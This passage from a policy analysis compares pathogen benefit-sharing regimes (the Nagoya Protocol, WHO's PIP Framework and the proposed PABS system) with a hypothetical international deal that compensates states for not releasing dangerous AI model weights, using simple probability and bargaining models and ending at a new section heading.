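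Mokgweetsi Masisi, Botswana's president at the time, still uses the episode to argue for binding benefits. In *An Equitable Pandemic Agreement is a Global Public Good* (Masisi and Weinstein, 2026), he and Michael Weinstein of the AIDS Healthcare Foundation complain that rich countries want pathogen sharing to be mandatory while manufacturers' duties stay "soft".

Earlier outbreaks had also shown that reporting a disease can be expensive for a country. During the SARS outbreak of 2003, hotels in China lost 80 per cent of their guests, according to *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency*. Some of that loss would have come from the disease itself and some from travellers' own caution. But a health ministry that expects such losses has a reason to delay reporting, even if it has no interest in bargaining. An offer of vaccines the following year may not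 make up for immediate border closures, so a deal that rewards sharing may also need to protect the country from being punished for it.

### Why restraint is different

Pathogen sharing can still work when many countries refuse to share. In the Resources essay *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, the economist Scott Barrett explains why some kinds of cooperation are more fragile than others. A global public good benefits every country, including those that didn't help pay for it. A single country could deflect an asteroid heading for Earth and save everyone, which Barrett calls a *single best effort*. Eradicating smallpox required every country to stop the disease within its borders, so success depended on the *weakest link*. The last naturally occurring case was in Somalia in 1977, and if health workers there had failed to contain it, smallpox might still exist. Climate change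 is somewhere in between, because it depends on the total of everyone's emissions.

Supplying the first sample of a new virus is close to a "single best effort" problem, where one country can be enough, because laboratories can grow more of the virus and pass it on. Tracking how the virus changes takes samples from many places, so it depends more on combined effort, as slowing climate change does. Keeping dangerous model weights off the internet is, by extension of Barrett's categories, a "weakest-link" problem, because a single release makes them available everywhere. Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* has a separate chapter on "mutual restraint", meaning agreements about what states ought not to do.

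Suppose five countries have the same virus, and each will independently share a sample with probability 0.5. The chance that at least one shares is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 0.97. Now suppose five countries could each release a dangerous model, and each will independently refrain with probability 0.9. The chance that all five refrain is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The second result is much worse even though each country is much more likely to cooperate, and adding more countries widens the gap.

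| | Five countries | Ten countries |
|---|---|---|
| At least one shares, if each does so with probability 0.5 | 0.97 | More than 0.99 |
| All refrain, if each does so with probability 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.35 |

For restraint by all five countries to be as likely as the sharing of one sample, each would have to refrain with a probability of about 0.994. The chance of restraint also falls over time. If each country has a 0.9 chance of refraining in a given year, the chance that all five refrain for five years is about 0.07. A country that refuses to share a virus this year can still share it next year, whereas a release is irreversible.

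The calculation assumes that each country decides independently, which is probably wrong, because countries may copy one another or respond to the same pressures. In the extreme case where all five always make the same choice, the chance of getting a sample falls to 0.5 and the chance of complete restraint rises to 0.9, so restraint becomes the more reliable of the two. An AI agreement could try to create this sort of dependence by making each state's promise conditional on the others', but this would help little if the first state to break its promise had already published the weights.

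The calculation also treats the probabilities as fixed, even though the purpose of a deal is to change them. It treats every release as equally harmful, but a state whose best model is well behind the leaders' might do little damage by publishing it.

Smallpox gives some hope because it shows that weakest-link problems don't always tempt countries to cheat. Barrett points out that each country had an interest in eliminating the disease as long as all the others did. But some countries could not eliminate it alone, and others were slow to pay for help. In *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett, 2007), he puts the global benefits of eradication at more than 400 times the costs, yet financing it was hard.

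AI restraint may lack that shared interest. A country that eliminated smallpox protected its own people, but a state that releases a powerful model might gain users, prestige or influence even if every other state has held back. If governments saw such a release as a serious danger to themselves, the problem would be more like smallpox eradication, and help with security and regulation might be enough. Otherwise, the deal has to compensate states for what they give up.

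### What each holdout can demand

Sharing and restraint also differ in what the participants can charge. Suppose five countries have the same virus, and a buyer needs a sample from only one of them. The sample is worth 100 to the buyer and costs each country 10 to supply. A country that asks for 40 will lose the sale to one that asks for 30, and the undercutting can continue until the price is close to 10 and the buyer keeps nearly all of the gain. The countries could avoid this by agreeing on common terms and refusing to sell for less. The PABS system would do something similar, which is why separate deals with the US are such a threat to it.

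Suppose that five holdouts could each release a dangerous model. Complete restraint is worth 100 to the states and developers that want it, and refraining costs each holdout 10. The total cost is 50, so an agreement would create a net gain of 50. Paying each holdout 15, for example, would cost the buyers 75, leaving them 25 better off and each holdout 5 better off.

But suppose each holdout demands 40. The demands come to 200, twice the value of the deal, and it collapses even though everyone could have gained from it. Demanding 40 can still make sense for any one holdout. If the other four have settled for 15 each, the buyers can pay the fifth up to 40 before the deal stops being worthwhile, and without the fifth signature they get nothing. If the other four have accepted only their costs, the fifth could demand as much as 60, so each holdout would like to be the last to sign. But the buyers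 can afford only one demand for 40, because two would leave 20 for the other three, whose costs add up to 30.

In this model, restraint by four holdouts is worthless without the fifth. In practice, partial restraint might slow the spread of dangerous models and give others time to prepare. If restraint by four were worth 70, the fifth would add only 30, and the buyers could turn down its demand for 40 and go ahead without it. A holdout with weak models would have less bargaining power than one near the frontier.

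The model also assumes that everyone knows the values and costs, and that each holdout makes one final demand. Real negotiators can lower their demands, and they can exaggerate what restraint would cost them because outsiders may find it hard to check. Buyers could reduce the problem by offering every holdout the same terms on condition that all accept, but a holdout might reasonably doubt that the buyers would abandon the whole agreement to avoid paying one state a little more.

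Refusing may also harm whoever refuses, which the model leaves out. Indonesia could withhold its samples for years, send a few, and stop again, but a holdout with an AI model can carry out its threat to release it only once. After that, it can no longer bargain over that AI model, and it may face the same dangers as everyone else. Negotiators who notice this may decide that the threat is a bluff, and if they are wrong, the holdout may release the AI model.

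Finally, the model fixes the number of holdouts at five, but a generous payment for AI restraint might encourage more states to build AI models that they could then offer not to release. Indonesia, by contrast, did not choose to have H5N1, and an offer of vaccines gave no other country a reason to acquire it.

Penalties for staying outside an agreement can lower what a holdout is able to demand. Anomaly's *Book Review* (2009) of *Why Cooperate?* describes how this worked under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Once enough countries had signed, members restricted trade with those that refused to comply, and the losses from staying out grew as more countries joined. The AI proposals to cut off trade or chips to uncertified states follow a similar logic. But Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, warn that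 linking trade to cooperation produces, at best, a coordination game, where each country's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. Most countries will join if they expect most others to, but they may also all wait. Anomaly points out that replacing the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer was fairly cheap. It would take a much larger penalty to change the mind of a state that regards open models as central to its economy.

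## The Nagoya Protocol: permits negotiated case by case

Negotiators finished the Nagoya Protocol in 2010, while governments were still arguing over Indonesia's bird flu samples. *Global Patterns in Access and Benefit-Sharing* (Ljungqvist, Weets and colleagues, 2024), a survey of national laws, reports that this argument influenced the negotiators. The protocol leaves each country to write its own access law, and it doesn't set a price for a virus or supply a standard contract. By 2024, according to the survey, 74 countries restricted access to their pathogens, and 53 made access conditional on sharing benefits.

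### One transaction from start to finish

Suppose a vaccine company in Germany wants a virus sample from a country that requires permission. The company must first find out which rules apply and who decides. Every party to the protocol should have a focal point to answer questions and a national authority to make decisions. By March 2026, 138 of the 142 parties had a focal point but only 105 had an authority, according to the CBD Secretariat's *Analysis of information from the national reports and other sources* (2026). An online database, the ABS Clearing-House, should contain each country's rules, but only 111 of the 181 documents that Ljungqvist and colleagues had identified were there. The company then applies to the authority, in some countries through an online portal.

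Next it needs the government's prior informed consent. Officials can refuse, and Malaysia's law lists national interest, ethical values and food security among the possible grounds. In some countries, an indigenous community with rights over the material must agree too. Among the parties that answered the question, 74 required prior informed consent in at least some cases and 21 did not.

The company and the country must also agree on what the company will owe. In Cameroon, consent is valid for one year and entitles the applicant to start negotiating the mutually agreed terms of a contract. Other countries combine consent and negotiation in one step. Palau's law lists 14 subjects that every contract must cover, including intellectual property and liability. One Ethiopian agreement set an upfront payment of $50,000, a licence fee of $2,000 a year, and a 3.5 per cent share of net profits. If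 a product under such a contract never makes a profit, the country gets only the fixed fees.

The provider then issues a permit, which becomes an *internationally recognised certificate of compliance* once the provider's authority publishes it in the Clearing-House. The company can use the certificate abroad to show that it obtained the sample legally. Parties reported issuing about 24,000 permits, but in March 2026 the Clearing-House held only 6,269 certificates. Some permits did not qualify, for example because they had no underlying contract, and many authorities had not yet published theirs.

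Back in Germany, the company has to deal with a *checkpoint*, an office that collects information about the use of foreign genetic material. In the EU, users declare during research, and again at the final stage of developing a product, that they have followed the provider's rules. The checkpoint can pass this information to the provider country. If the documents look wrong, German officials can ask the provider whether its law applies. But some focal points never replied, and Germany had to drop those cases. Only 65 parties had set up checkpoints, and 33 reported that theirs had received any information from users.

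Finally, the company pays on the schedule set in the contract. A fee may arrive with the permit, but a royalty can take years or decades, during which the provider has to keep track of a company in another country. Peru and South Africa require users to report annually on how they are carrying out the terms.

### Emergencies and specialised agreements

Two provisions of the protocol matter most for pathogens. Under Article 8(b), parties must give "due regard" to present or imminent emergencies that threaten human, animal or plant health. They may also consider the need for fast access and benefit-sharing, including affordable treatments for people who need them. Each government can therefore decide what changes in an emergency.

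France doesn't require consent for samples that laboratories collect to monitor or control serious health risks. Cameroon, India and Malawi plan for a faster procedure. Spain can grant immediate access and leave the contract for later. The user must then negotiate terms after six months, and agrees to hand over its net profits from the provisional period if it doesn't. Spain has reported one such case. Settling the terms later makes sense in an outbreak, but few vaccine developers will have made any profit after six months, so the penalty may not worry them much.

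It is hard to tell how many countries make real allowance for emergencies. The CBD Secretariat reports that 81 parties paid due regard to them, but its breakdown of the answers adds up to 61, which also fits its regional percentages. Some parties said yes only because they don't regulate access at all. In a study for a drug industry federation, the law firm Covington & Burling found a public health exception in only 12 of 92 countries with access laws (reported in Fletcher 2023, *Pathogen Sharing*). The counts differ partly because a government can say that it has considered emergencies without writing an exception into its law.

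Article 4(4) exempts material covered by a specialised international ABS agreement from the Nagoya Protocol, for the countries and purposes concerned. The agreement must be consistent with the aims of the biodiversity treaties. Many parties treat the PIP Framework as such an agreement, and India and Malaysia exclude materials under specialised agreements from their national permit procedures.

But seasonal flu strains and the Zika and Ebola viruses fall outside the PIP Framework, so the provider's own law still applies to them. Some of them might eventually come under the PABS system.

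### What countries have been paid

Governments' first national reports on the protocol give an idea of how much money it has produced. Van Vooren and Gevrenova, two lawyers at Covington, went through 103 reports that countries uploaded in the first half of 2026. Sixty-five of these countries had national ABS laws, and 22 of them had received money. The total was about $54 million, including about $4 million for traditional knowledge about how to use genetic resources.

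About 92 per cent of the money went to five countries: India, Costa Rica, South Africa, Indonesia and Brazil. India alone received $35.1 million. The reports covered an average of eight and a half years, so the total comes to about $6.2 million a year, or $96,000 for each of the 65 countries with a law.

Covington advises the drug industry, and Van Vooren has been its lead lawyer on the Pandemic Agreement negotiations, so the CBD Secretariat's own count is a useful check.

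| | Van Vooren and Gevrenova | CBD Secretariat |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on the protocol | 103 | 96, plus other official sources |
| Countries that received money | 22 | 28, though only 23 countries gave amounts |
| Total | About $54 million | About $53 million |
| India | $35.1 million | $34.6 million |
| Costa Rica | $5.3 million | $5.3 million |
| South Africa | $4.6 million | $4.6 million |

The two totals are very close, but both rely largely on the same government reports, so their agreement shows that the lawyers added up the figures fairly but doesn't show that governments recorded every payment. The Secretariat's total is an average of a low and a high estimate, because some reports were ambiguous.

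The true sum could well be higher, because many governments have no system for tracking benefits. South Korea keeps the amounts confidential to protect trade secrets, and South Africa leaves out payments that companies make directly to people who harvest plants. Some commercial projects had not yet reached the market, and most permits were for non-commercial research, which may never produce revenue.

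Neither analysis separates pathogens from other genetic resources. The Secretariat's examples of successful deals mostly involve plants, such as East African sandalwood in Ethiopia, so the total is a poor guide to what a country could earn from a virus.

### What the system costs to run

Van Vooren and Gevrenova estimate that a large company spends between several hundred thousand and several million dollars a year complying with ABS laws, and that a few spend more than $10 million. One of those few could spend more on compliance than all the reporting countries together receive in an average year. Even at the lower end, 20 companies spending $500,000 each would together spend $10 million.

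These estimates come from the firm's own legal practice and aren't backed by published data. They also reflect the experience of companies that take compliance seriously enough to hire a law firm. But governments also acknowledged, in their reports to the CBD Secretariat, that users struggle with outdated information, slow replies from authorities, and rules that differ from country to country.

The protocol also creates work and expense for governments. British officials had so many research projects to check that they built an automated tool, which screened 62,973 of them for possible relevance to the protocol. Provider countries need specialists in biodiversity law, genetics and contract negotiation, who may be scarce. Brazil's benefit-sharing fund spent at least $315,000 on administration and related costs between 2020 and May 2025. Van Vooren and Gevrenova calculate that this is about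 16 per cent of the $2 million that Brazil received, but that revenue came in over about 25 years, so the share for recent years could be quite different.

The lawyers conclude that transaction costs absorb money that could have gone to conservation. This seems only partly right, since a company that saved a million dollars on compliance would not have to give it to a provider country. The lawyers favour a common fund for sequence data, which would collect contributions without a separate negotiation for each use.

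Weak enforcement could also explain the low payments. Van Vooren and Gevrenova say that, in their experience, companies are not avoiding their obligations. The Secretariat also reports very little identified non-compliance, with only 19 parties having dealt with any cases. But with so few working checkpoints, many violations could go unnoticed. Companies can also avoid paying without breaking any law. According to Fletcher, many of the scientists Covington interviewed for its earlier study preferred "unburdened" samples from countries without access rules. Some waited for an infected traveller to bring the pathogen to such a country.

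Simpler contracts should help if complexity is the main reason for the low payments, but if the main reason is that companies can easily go elsewhere, they will still choose a free sample over one that comes with a simpler contract.

### Delays to pathogen samples

IFPMA, the federation of drug companies that commissioned Covington's study, makes the most specific claim about delays. It says vaccine manufacturers have reported waiting between three weeks and nine months for seasonal influenza samples since 2018. A sample that arrives nine months late can't contribute to the seasonal vaccine it was meant for.

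However, the federation gives only a range, and does not say how many samples arrived late, which countries they came from, or how long manufacturers waited before the protocol. If one sample took nine months and most others took three weeks, the problem would be much smaller than if nine months were common. Shipping, export licences or a shortage of laboratory staff can also hold up samples, so permits may not have caused all of the delay.

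At least five of Covington's interviewees mentioned the trouble over Brazil's Zika samples, which had kept laboratories from testing diagnostics against the local strain. In another case from the interviews, a European biobank could not share a sample during an mpox outbreak because a national authority never answered a permit request. These accounts show how a permit system can fail, but they don't establish how often it does.

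Fletcher's report also has evidence on the other side. Van Vooren praised the long-established influenza and polio networks for sharing samples efficiently, which he put down to decades of cooperation and personal trust. Some flu samples may still face serious delays, but his account suggests these aren't typical of the network. Thomas Cueni, then head of IFPMA, said "nobody really cared" about the protocol's ABS rules during COVID-19, because everyone agreed that public health came first. He feared countries would be less accommodating next time.

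IFPMA claims that a one-month delay in getting the sequence of the COVID-19 virus could have led to another 400,000 deaths. Developers actually got the sequence within weeks of the first reported cases, so the estimate illustrates how much a delay could matter but is not evidence that the protocol caused one.

The survey by Ljungqvist and colleagues provides better data on the laws, but the researchers did not examine how far governments enforce them or how they affect research. Measuring the effect on research would require comparing the dates of requests and deliveries before and after a country adopted its rules, preferably alongside countries that had adopted none. Permits have probably delayed some pathogen research, but we can't tell from IFPMA's range by how much.

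### Benefits other than money

The protocol's defenders can reasonably object to judging it by revenue alone. According to the CBD Secretariat, 59 parties had received non-monetary benefits, more than twice as many as had received money. The most common of these benefits were research results, followed by scientific collaboration, joint publications and training. Researchers in Malawi got hands-on training in genomic analysis, and several of the country's PhD students received funding. For a country that expects outbreaks, the ability to sequence a virus at home may be worth more than a small access fee.

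Some local benefits are also easy to miss in a national total. A sandalwood project in Ethiopia created more than 130 permanent jobs and paid for the electricity that gave a village water around the clock. In India, payments reached more than 10,000 local biodiversity committees.

The protocol also recognises a country's right to decide what happens to its genetic resources. Van Vooren and Gevrenova acknowledge this and describe it as part of a wider cultural shift. A government that had discovered a foreign patent on its virus, as Indonesia did, might value the right to be asked even if the eventual payment was small. But asking takes time, and when a pathogen is dangerous, the delay harms other countries too.

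Legal recognition doesn't guarantee much in practice. In August, the *Statement on behalf of the International Indigenous Forum on Biodiversity* (2026) expressed concern that progress had been only moderate. The Öko-Institut's *Nagoya Protocol*, a study of provider countries' experiences, describes progress towards fairer negotiations but persistent gaps in implementation. Governments also disagree about who should pay to close such gaps. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026) reported that a dispute over funding resurfaced when governments reviewed the protocol that August.

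### Negotiating AI access state by state

An AI deal could work the same way, with each state negotiating its own access guarantee. If 50 states each dealt with four developers, they would have 200 contracts to negotiate. Standard contracts, which the PIP Framework uses for influenza, would avoid much of this work.

Small states would probably face the same shortage of expertise when negotiating for AI access. They would need people who could judge a developer's offer, just as they now need people who can negotiate over genetic resources. A promise of access to a named model could lose most of its value within a year or two, so they would also have to renegotiate as new models replaced old ones, unless their contracts already covered the new ones.

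Tracking users should be much easier for AI than for pathogens. A provider country may not know which foreign laboratory holds its virus, so the Nagoya system needs certificates and checkpoints abroad. The developer of a closed model already has customer accounts and can record how much each customer uses. It can see that a ministry is using its service without a checkpoint abroad, and can show fairly easily whether the ministry has received the computing time it was promised. The developer may still not know who is behind an account if the customer resells access or gives a false identity, and none of this helps with open-weight models.

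But customer records can't show whether a state is keeping its commitments. A government could use its guaranteed service while secretly training a model it had agreed not to build. Checking for this would require inspections or information about chips, and a separate arrangement for every state would multiply the work. A promise not to release weights is easier to check because everyone can see a public release, but the violation would be visible only after it could no longer be undone.

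An AI deal could also avoid the long wait for benefits, because a developer can provide access to an existing model as soon as both sides agree. The developer could also provide access while the two sides were still working out the details, much as Spain allows provisional access in an emergency, and end it if the talks failed.

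## Influenza contracts signed before the pandemic

The makers of most of the world's influenza vaccine have promised WHO part of whatever they produce in the next flu pandemic. They did so under the PIP Framework, which settled the H5N1 dispute in 2011 and uses two standard contracts instead of the Nagoya Protocol's case-by-case negotiation. Huvos (2026), in *Message from the Head of the PIP Framework Secretariat, Anne Huvos*, calls the Framework the only functioning global access and benefit-sharing system in public health.

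### From virus sample to vaccine promise

A national laboratory that finds a flu virus with pandemic potential sends a sample to the network that Indonesia stopped supplying, now called the Global Influenza Surveillance and Response System (GISRS). The first contract, a Standard Material Transfer Agreement known as SMTA1, covers every transfer between GISRS laboratories, so they don't have to negotiate terms each time.

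A company or university outside the network must sign the second contract, SMTA2, with WHO to get the virus. WHO receives the products promised in the contract and distributes them.

WHO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreements (SMTA2) and other contracts* describes how the organisation tracks recipients. A public online database records each movement of a virus into, within and out of the network, and each shipment includes a notice that the recipient must sign a contract with WHO. Except in special circumstances, recipients can pass the virus on only to others that have such a contract. Without this rule, one company could sign and then supply all its competitors.

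The model contract that WHO published in 2011, and has since amended, contains a menu of commitments. Recipients choose according to what they make.

| Recipient | Must choose | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of vaccines or antiviral medicines | At least two | Donate at least 10 per cent of pandemic vaccine production; reserve at least 10 per cent for WHO at affordable prices; donate or reserve courses of antivirals; license technology to manufacturers in developing countries on fair terms; grant royalty-free licences to those manufacturers or to WHO |
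| Makers of other products, such as diagnostic tests | At least one | Either of the licensing options; donate or reserve test kits; strengthen laboratories in developing countries; help to transfer technology |
| Universities and other research bodies | None | Consider contributing, for example by training laboratory staff |

The vaccine commitments apply to "real time" production. A company that has promised 10 per cent must hand over ten of every hundred doses as it makes them, so WHO doesn't have to wait until richer customers have received their orders. Because the commitment is a percentage, WHO receives more doses if the company produces more than forecast, and none if production fails.

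Rawlings, Kim and Huvos (2026), who all work for WHO, give the latest figures in *Equity and Pandemic Influenza Vaccine Response*. WHO has signed 17 contracts with vaccine manufacturers that together should account for 87 per cent of pandemic flu vaccine production. The contracts secure about 11 per cent of expected world output, or an average of nearly 13 per cent of the signatories' output. In the best case, WHO would receive about 940 million doses in the first twelve months of production, enough for 470 million people if each needed two doses.

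WHO has secured much less of other products. It can count on up to 5 million courses of antivirals and 250,000 diagnostic kits, according to its *15 years of PIP implementation*. WHO has signed more than 100 contracts, but most are with universities and research institutes, which don't have to promise anything. Of the 76 research bodies listed on WHO's contracts page, 29 offered a contribution anyway, usually training.

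### The annual payments

The framework also brings in money between pandemics. Companies that make flu vaccines, medicines or tests and use GISRS pay WHO an annual *Partnership Contribution*. These payments have totalled $355 million since 2012, according to Morich, Strobeyko and colleagues (2026) in *Governing Pandemics Snapshot*. The yearly amount was about $28 million and rose to $33.7 million in 2025. Companies have paid 97 per cent of what WHO expected from them.

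The reports on the Nagoya Protocol showed receipts of about $6 million a year for all genetic resources combined. The PIP Framework collects more than five times as much for one kind of virus, without having to trace which product came from which sample.

Suerie Moon, who wrote the briefing's article on finance, thinks the main reason is the market for seasonal flu products. WHO can divide the bill according to each company's sales because flu companies sell products every year. The contribution is less than 0.4 per cent of the seasonal vaccine market alone, which was worth an estimated $9 billion in 2025. Most companies that work on other pathogens with pandemic potential are small, depend on public funding and have few or no sales. Moon concludes that the same formula would raise very little from them, and that governments would have to pay for a wider system at first.

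The money has supported work in 86 countries. Rawlings and colleagues report that it directly helped 37 WHO member states update their pandemic plans and 11 write or revise plans for distributing vaccines. A country can't make much use of donated vaccines if its regulator can't approve them, and the money also helped 16 states raise their medicines regulators to the third level of WHO's scale, which WHO describes as stable and well-functioning.

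COVID-19 partly tested this preparatory work. Of 48 countries whose regulators had received help under the framework, 47 licensed at least one COVID-19 vaccine. Eight of them had received no vaccine in the 2009 flu pandemic but licensed a COVID-19 vaccine within 15 days of WHO's emergency approval. The results are encouraging, but Rawlings and colleagues don't compare these countries with ones that received no help. Vaccines were also much more widely available by the end of the COVID-19 pandemic than in 2009, so some of the 47 would probably have licensed one without help.

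### Why companies sign

Flu vaccine manufacturers sign mainly because they need the virus. GISRS laboratories have the new strains and can refuse to send them to a company that rejects the terms. The rule on onward transfer stops the company from getting them through another recipient. A manufacturer could look for a sample outside the network, but it would have to find one quickly and would lose access to the laboratories' work on the strain.

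Signing also costs a company fairly little. It gives up vaccine only in an influenza pandemic, and WHO pays for any doses the company has merely reserved. The annual contribution is small compared with sales. Flu companies depend on the same network for the strains in their seasonal vaccines, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with it.

WHO can refuse to send a virus until the recipient signs a contract, but a delay over terms also delays the vaccine. According to Strobeyko's article on contracts in the *Snapshot* briefing, the rule against sending viruses to recipients without a contract sometimes slowed urgent public health work. WHO and its partners therefore began to allow shipments while negotiations continued. A recipient that won't accept the obligations must cancel its request. Shipping early helps in an emergency, but WHO loses some of its bargaining power once the company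 has the virus.

### Differences between the signed contracts

Strobeyko compared the contracts that companies and universities had signed and found that these "standard" agreements vary considerably. They share core legal terms, including the limit on transferring the virus to others, but differ in their vaccine commitments, their rules on disputes and the events that excuse a company from delivering.

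Many manufacturers promised a package of 10 per cent, donating 8 per cent and reserving 2 per cent at affordable prices. A company that chose both vaccine options in the 2011 model at their headline rates would have owed 20 per cent. Strobeyko considers the smaller package arguably consistent with the model, because a footnote allows WHO to negotiate within a range of 5 to 20 per cent. But the footnote is attached to each option, and a 2 per cent reservation is below that range. His reading works best if the range applies to the package as a whole.

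Some contracts require binding arbitration of disputes. The Japanese manufacturer Denka Seiken agreed to arbitration in Geneva under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce. Other contracts start with conciliation, in which a third party helps the two sides settle but can't impose a decision, and some of these provide for no further step. The model contract left the parties to agree on liability, so WHO had to negotiate who would pay if something went wrong.

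The most worrying differences concern *force majeure*, the clause that excuses a party when an event outside its control prevents it from carrying out the contract. Strobeyko cites an analysis by the legal scholar Rourke, who found broad and often confidential force majeure clauses in the manufacturers' contracts. Some define force majeure to include pandemic influenza, so a company could argue that the event for which it had promised vaccine also released it from the promise. It is uncertain whether an arbitrator would accept this, but a six-month dispute would be long enough to keep the doses from the people who needed them first.

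Confidential "term sheets" attached to the contracts make it harder to judge how far the 940 million doses can be relied on. Outsiders can see that a company has signed, but not always what it has to do or when it may stop.

For future contracts, Strobeyko recommends fixing the legal terms but leaving companies some choice over the benefits they provide. Every company would have the same rules on disputes and force majeure, and a pandemic emergency would not excuse a company from its obligations. Liability terms could differ between types of manufacturer, but companies would no longer negotiate them individually. A vaccine maker could still offer doses while a small research company offered something else. He also wants strict limits on confidentiality.

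He doesn't expect WHO to take large companies to arbitration very often, because they can afford long legal fights. Disputes would go to conciliation first, and to arbitration for bad faith or serious breaches. WHO could also suspend a company's access to pathogens. Suspension seems a useful threat before an outbreak. The threat is much weaker once a company has the virus and a finished vaccine, because the company then needs nothing more from the network.

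Governments could agree on these principles now and leave the detailed drafting to lawyers, rather than negotiate every clause. However, countries are still arguing about how much the Pandemic Agreement's contracts should fix in advance.

### Gaps and untested promises

The framework covers only influenza, so it gave WHO no claim on COVID-19 vaccines and would give it none in a pandemic caused by another coronavirus or an unknown virus.

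Even for influenza, a company has to sign a contract only if it receives physical material. ASIL notes that the framework encourages countries to share sequence data promptly but doesn't regulate it. Hampton (2023), in *Pathogen dematerialization and the ABS loophole*, argues that companies could therefore develop products from a digital sequence without owing anything in return. This gap matters less for existing manufacturers, because the major ones have signed and their promises still apply if they later work from sequence data alone. A new company that designs an mRNA flu vaccine from a public database doesn't have to sign unless it also receives a physical sample, which it may still want for testing.

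No influenza pandemic has occurred since 2011, so nobody knows whether the companies would deliver. Hampton doubts that the promises are large enough and notes that much of the praise for the framework is based on how people expect it to work. WHO's percentages are good evidence that companies were willing to sign, but much weaker evidence of what those companies would do if their own governments demanded every dose.

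Governments could also stop a willing company from delivering. Rawlings and colleagues acknowledge that the contracts are subject to national customs and export rules, and that vaccine-producing countries restricted exports during COVID-19. WHO's contracts are with manufacturers and give it no power over the governments that control exports. The 17 contracts spread this risk over several companies, but WHO could still lose a large part of its supply if a few large producing countries blocked exports at once.

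### Binding manufacturers where they sell

Love, of Knowledge Ecology International, proposes instead to make a WHO supply contract a condition of selling a pandemic product, which would bind companies at a later stage. He argues that governments have more reliable power over a manufacturer when it asks them to approve or buy a product than when it looks for a pathogen.

Under Love's proposal, companies would owe the same share of their vaccine before they could sell it in a participating country, so nobody would need to find out where they got the virus. Suppose one firm receives a sample through WHO, another gets one under a bilateral deal with the US, and a third works from a downloaded sequence. All three would owe that share, whereas a system based on access might give WHO a claim on only the first firm.

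Love gives two further reasons for the change. Tracking every use of a pathogen or sequence may be technically impractical, whereas a regulator always knows which company has applied to sell a vaccine. Conditions on access also hinder scientists who need to work together quickly. The drug industry shares the second concern. IFPMA's *Statement on PABS Instrument* (2026) warns of a shift away from the open sharing of pathogens and data in recent outbreaks. But a company that wants open access to pathogens may still object to a supply duty when it applies for approval.

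The scheme would need to include governments with large markets, because a manufacturer might choose not to sell in a small country that imposes the condition alone. If the US stayed out, a company could sell there first and decide later whether access to the other markets was worth signing a contract.

The threat may also be hard to carry out. During a pandemic, a health minister would have to keep an effective vaccine from the country's own people until the manufacturer promised doses to foreigners. Few ministers would hold out for long, and the manufacturer would know that. The manufacturer might also have already sold its first months of production by then, so even if it gave in, it could deliver late.

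Governments could avoid much of this problem by imposing the condition earlier. Flu companies need approval for their seasonal vaccines, and delaying one of those over a missing contract would pose a smaller risk to public health. For other diseases, governments sometimes buy vaccines for stockpiles before an outbreak, and they finance many of the small companies that Moon describes. They could make the supply contract a condition of the purchase or the grant. A company that needed a grant would then sign years before it had a product in urgent demand.

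Negotiators have begun to discuss incentives of this kind. *Pre-IGWG7 informals outcomes*, a summary of talks in June and July 2026, records that some delegations doubted whether access alone would persuade companies to sign when they could find the material elsewhere. It also lists other delegations' suggestions, including research funding, help with clinical trials and possibly advantages in public procurement. Another suggestion was legal certainty, meaning that a company with a contract would know which obligations came with using the pathogen.

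Love's proposal seems better than sample-based contracts at reaching companies that never use the network, but it depends much more on the political will of rich governments. Companies that expect to make 87 per cent of pandemic flu vaccine have already signed contracts under the PIP Framework, so giving those up would make little sense. Conditions on approval, grants and purchases would be most useful for other diseases and for new companies.

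### Who would bind an AI developer

OpenAI and Anthropic don't need anything like a virus sample from a state that refrains from releasing a powerful model, because they can train their own models without that model's weights. They might benefit from the state's restraint, since fewer dangerous models would circulate and they would face less competition from free ones. But they would benefit just as much if another developer supplied the access promised to the state in return.

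Companies sign PIP contracts mainly to get viruses, which a GISRS laboratory can refuse to a company that hasn't signed. AI developers lack a comparable motive, because if a state keeps its model private, the developers that haven't signed benefit too. Each developer would therefore prefer its competitors to provide the access guarantee.

A developer's home government could fill the gap with a law requiring every company that trains models above a certain level of capability to serve the states that refrain, on terms set by an international agreement. The law would cover developers that would never have volunteered, and no company could gain an advantage by refusing. This would probably be the most effective way to make companies deliver the service if they can't easily move their staff and data centres abroad.

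The recipient state would have less reason to be satisfied, because the law that created the duty could be repealed after an election, and the home government could block the service with export controls, much as governments held back COVID-19 vaccines. A separate contract between the developer and an international body would give the recipient somewhere to complain, but it wouldn't override an export ban. The home government would have to promise not to impose one, or at least accept limits on when it could.

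Market access would work more like Love's proposal. States that refrain could let a developer sell AI services in their countries only if it signed the guarantee. The developer's decision would depend heavily on the size of the market. If the guarantee used 5 per cent of its computing capacity and the states demanding it brought in 2 per cent of its revenue, the developer might reasonably leave. It would have a strong reason to sign if those states joined with others and together accounted for 30 per cent of its revenue.

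But a state that shut out a developer would lose the service it was trying to secure, and a government whose ministries and businesses already relied on that service might give in first. The threat would be more credible if several developers offered similar models, because the state could exclude one and use another. It would also be more credible if the coalition's larger economies applied the rule on behalf of the smaller ones. Trager and colleagues' proposed certification scheme would restrict trade with states that lacked proper AI regulation, and members could apply a similar rule to companies that refused to sign.

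Public purchase relies more on money than on threats. Governments that buy AI services for their own use could require suppliers to reserve some capacity for states that refrain. This would have little effect on a developer that earned most of its income from private customers. Alternatively, governments that wanted restraint could set up a fund to buy the access directly. The developer would sign for the payment, as it would with any large customer.

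A fund would cost its members more than a legal duty would, because a legal duty puts at least part of the expense on the developers. The PIP Framework's steady income came from an industry with regular sales. The leading AI developers also have paying customers, so a small levy on their revenue could cover some of the fund's costs. Payment alone wouldn't guarantee access if computing capacity was short and another customer offered more. The contract would have to give the states that refrain a fixed claim on capacity, and the developer's home government would still have to allow the export. But a fund could buy from developers in more than one country, so one government's export ban wouldn't cut off all the promised access.

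## Sequence data and the problem of tracing use

The obligations in the Nagoya Protocol and the PIP Framework apply mainly to physical samples, and negotiators have spent ten years trying to extend such obligations to sequence data. Even if governments agree that a company owes something for using a sequence, someone still has to show that the company used it.

### From a patient in Guinea to an American drug

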